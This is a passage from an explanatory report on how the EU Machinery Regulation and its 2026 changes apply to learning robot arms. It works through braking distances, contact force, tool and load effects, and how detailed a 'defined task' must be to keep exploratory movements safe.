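The rules are still changing. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* lists a 2023 correction, which moved the application date from 14 to 20 January 2027, and a 2024 amendment on emergency procedures for goods needed in a crisis. A change from July 2026 matters more for learning agents. To avoid overlap with the AI Act, the European Union removed machinery from the direct application of most of that act's requirements for high-risk AI. The European Commission must now add equivalent requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation,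 to apply by 2 August 2028.

The Machinery Regulation will therefore apply without them for about 18 months. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the existing safety requirements apply in full during this time, but no harmonised standards on AI are available under the Regulation yet. Harmonised standards give manufacturers an accepted way to show that they comply. In the meantime, manufacturers may use the AI Act's standards where these exist. A further amendment on digitalisation and common specifications was at the proposal stage in June 2026 (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026).

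### Harm inside the permitted space

Engineers can define a movement space before training begins. If they enter its boundary in the braking check as a fixed obstacle, the arm will stay inside it also during exploration.

The boundary also limits the arm's speed, because an arm inside the permitted space can already be moving too fast to stay there. With the reaction and braking figures above, an arm moving towards the boundary at 1 m/s needs 0.3 m to stop. When the arm is 0.1 m from the boundary, it may approach at no more than 0.5 m/s. A boundary defined only as a list of permitted positions would leave out this speed limit.

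**A movement can cause harm even when the arm stays inside its movement space.** Suppose an arm polishes a metal part, and each millimetre that the tool presses into the surface adds 100 newtons of force. The task needs 50 newtons, so the tool should press in half a millimetre. An exploratory movement that goes 2 mm deeper presses with 250 newtons, roughly the weight of a 25 kg sack, but the two positions are almost the same on a drawing of the movement space.

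Kiemel's torque limits would not necessarily prevent this, because they protect the robot. A joint that is allowed to exert 150 newton-metres can push with 300 newtons at a distance of half a metre. If a hand is in the way, the force must stay below what the hand can withstand, and power and force limiting is meant to ensure this.

Changing an arm's tool can make a familiar path dangerous. Even on the same path, stopping the arm is a much weaker protection when it carries a blade than when it carries a padded gripper. An agent that controls the gripper can also drop a part without moving the arm.

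The load also affects stopping. If a heavy part increases the stopping time from 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, the person can cover 1.12 m instead of 0.8 m, and the arm needs 0.3 m to brake instead of 0.2 m. The separation distance before adding C and Z rises from 1.1 to 1.52 m. If the safety system still uses the figure for an empty gripper, the arm will start braking too late. Engineers can avoid this by always assuming the heaviest permitted load, but the arm will then make unnecessary stops when it carries less.

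Annex III of the Regulation addresses these dangers by requiring that a piece held by the machine not fall or be ejected, and that there be protection against contact with very hot or cold parts. But it specifies only the harm to prevent, and leaves the manufacturer to work out which actions could cause it.

The phrase "defined task" could rule out some unsafe actions if the definition is detailed enough. A manufacturer might define the task only as "move parts from the belt to the pallet", which sets no limits on force, tools or loads. The definition could also require the arm to use a particular gripper, carry at most 5 kg, press with at most 50 newtons and keep the gripper closed except above the belt and the pallet. Software can enforce most of these limits as action constraints, although the force limit needs a sensor or a model of the contact. The Regulation does not specify how detailed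 the definition has to be.

Some limits depend on what the arm is carrying. Liu and colleagues' robot had to keep its cup upright as well as avoid the person. Tilting the cup would have been harmless if it was empty, but spilled boiling water could burn someone even if the arm stayed within its space and stopped in time.
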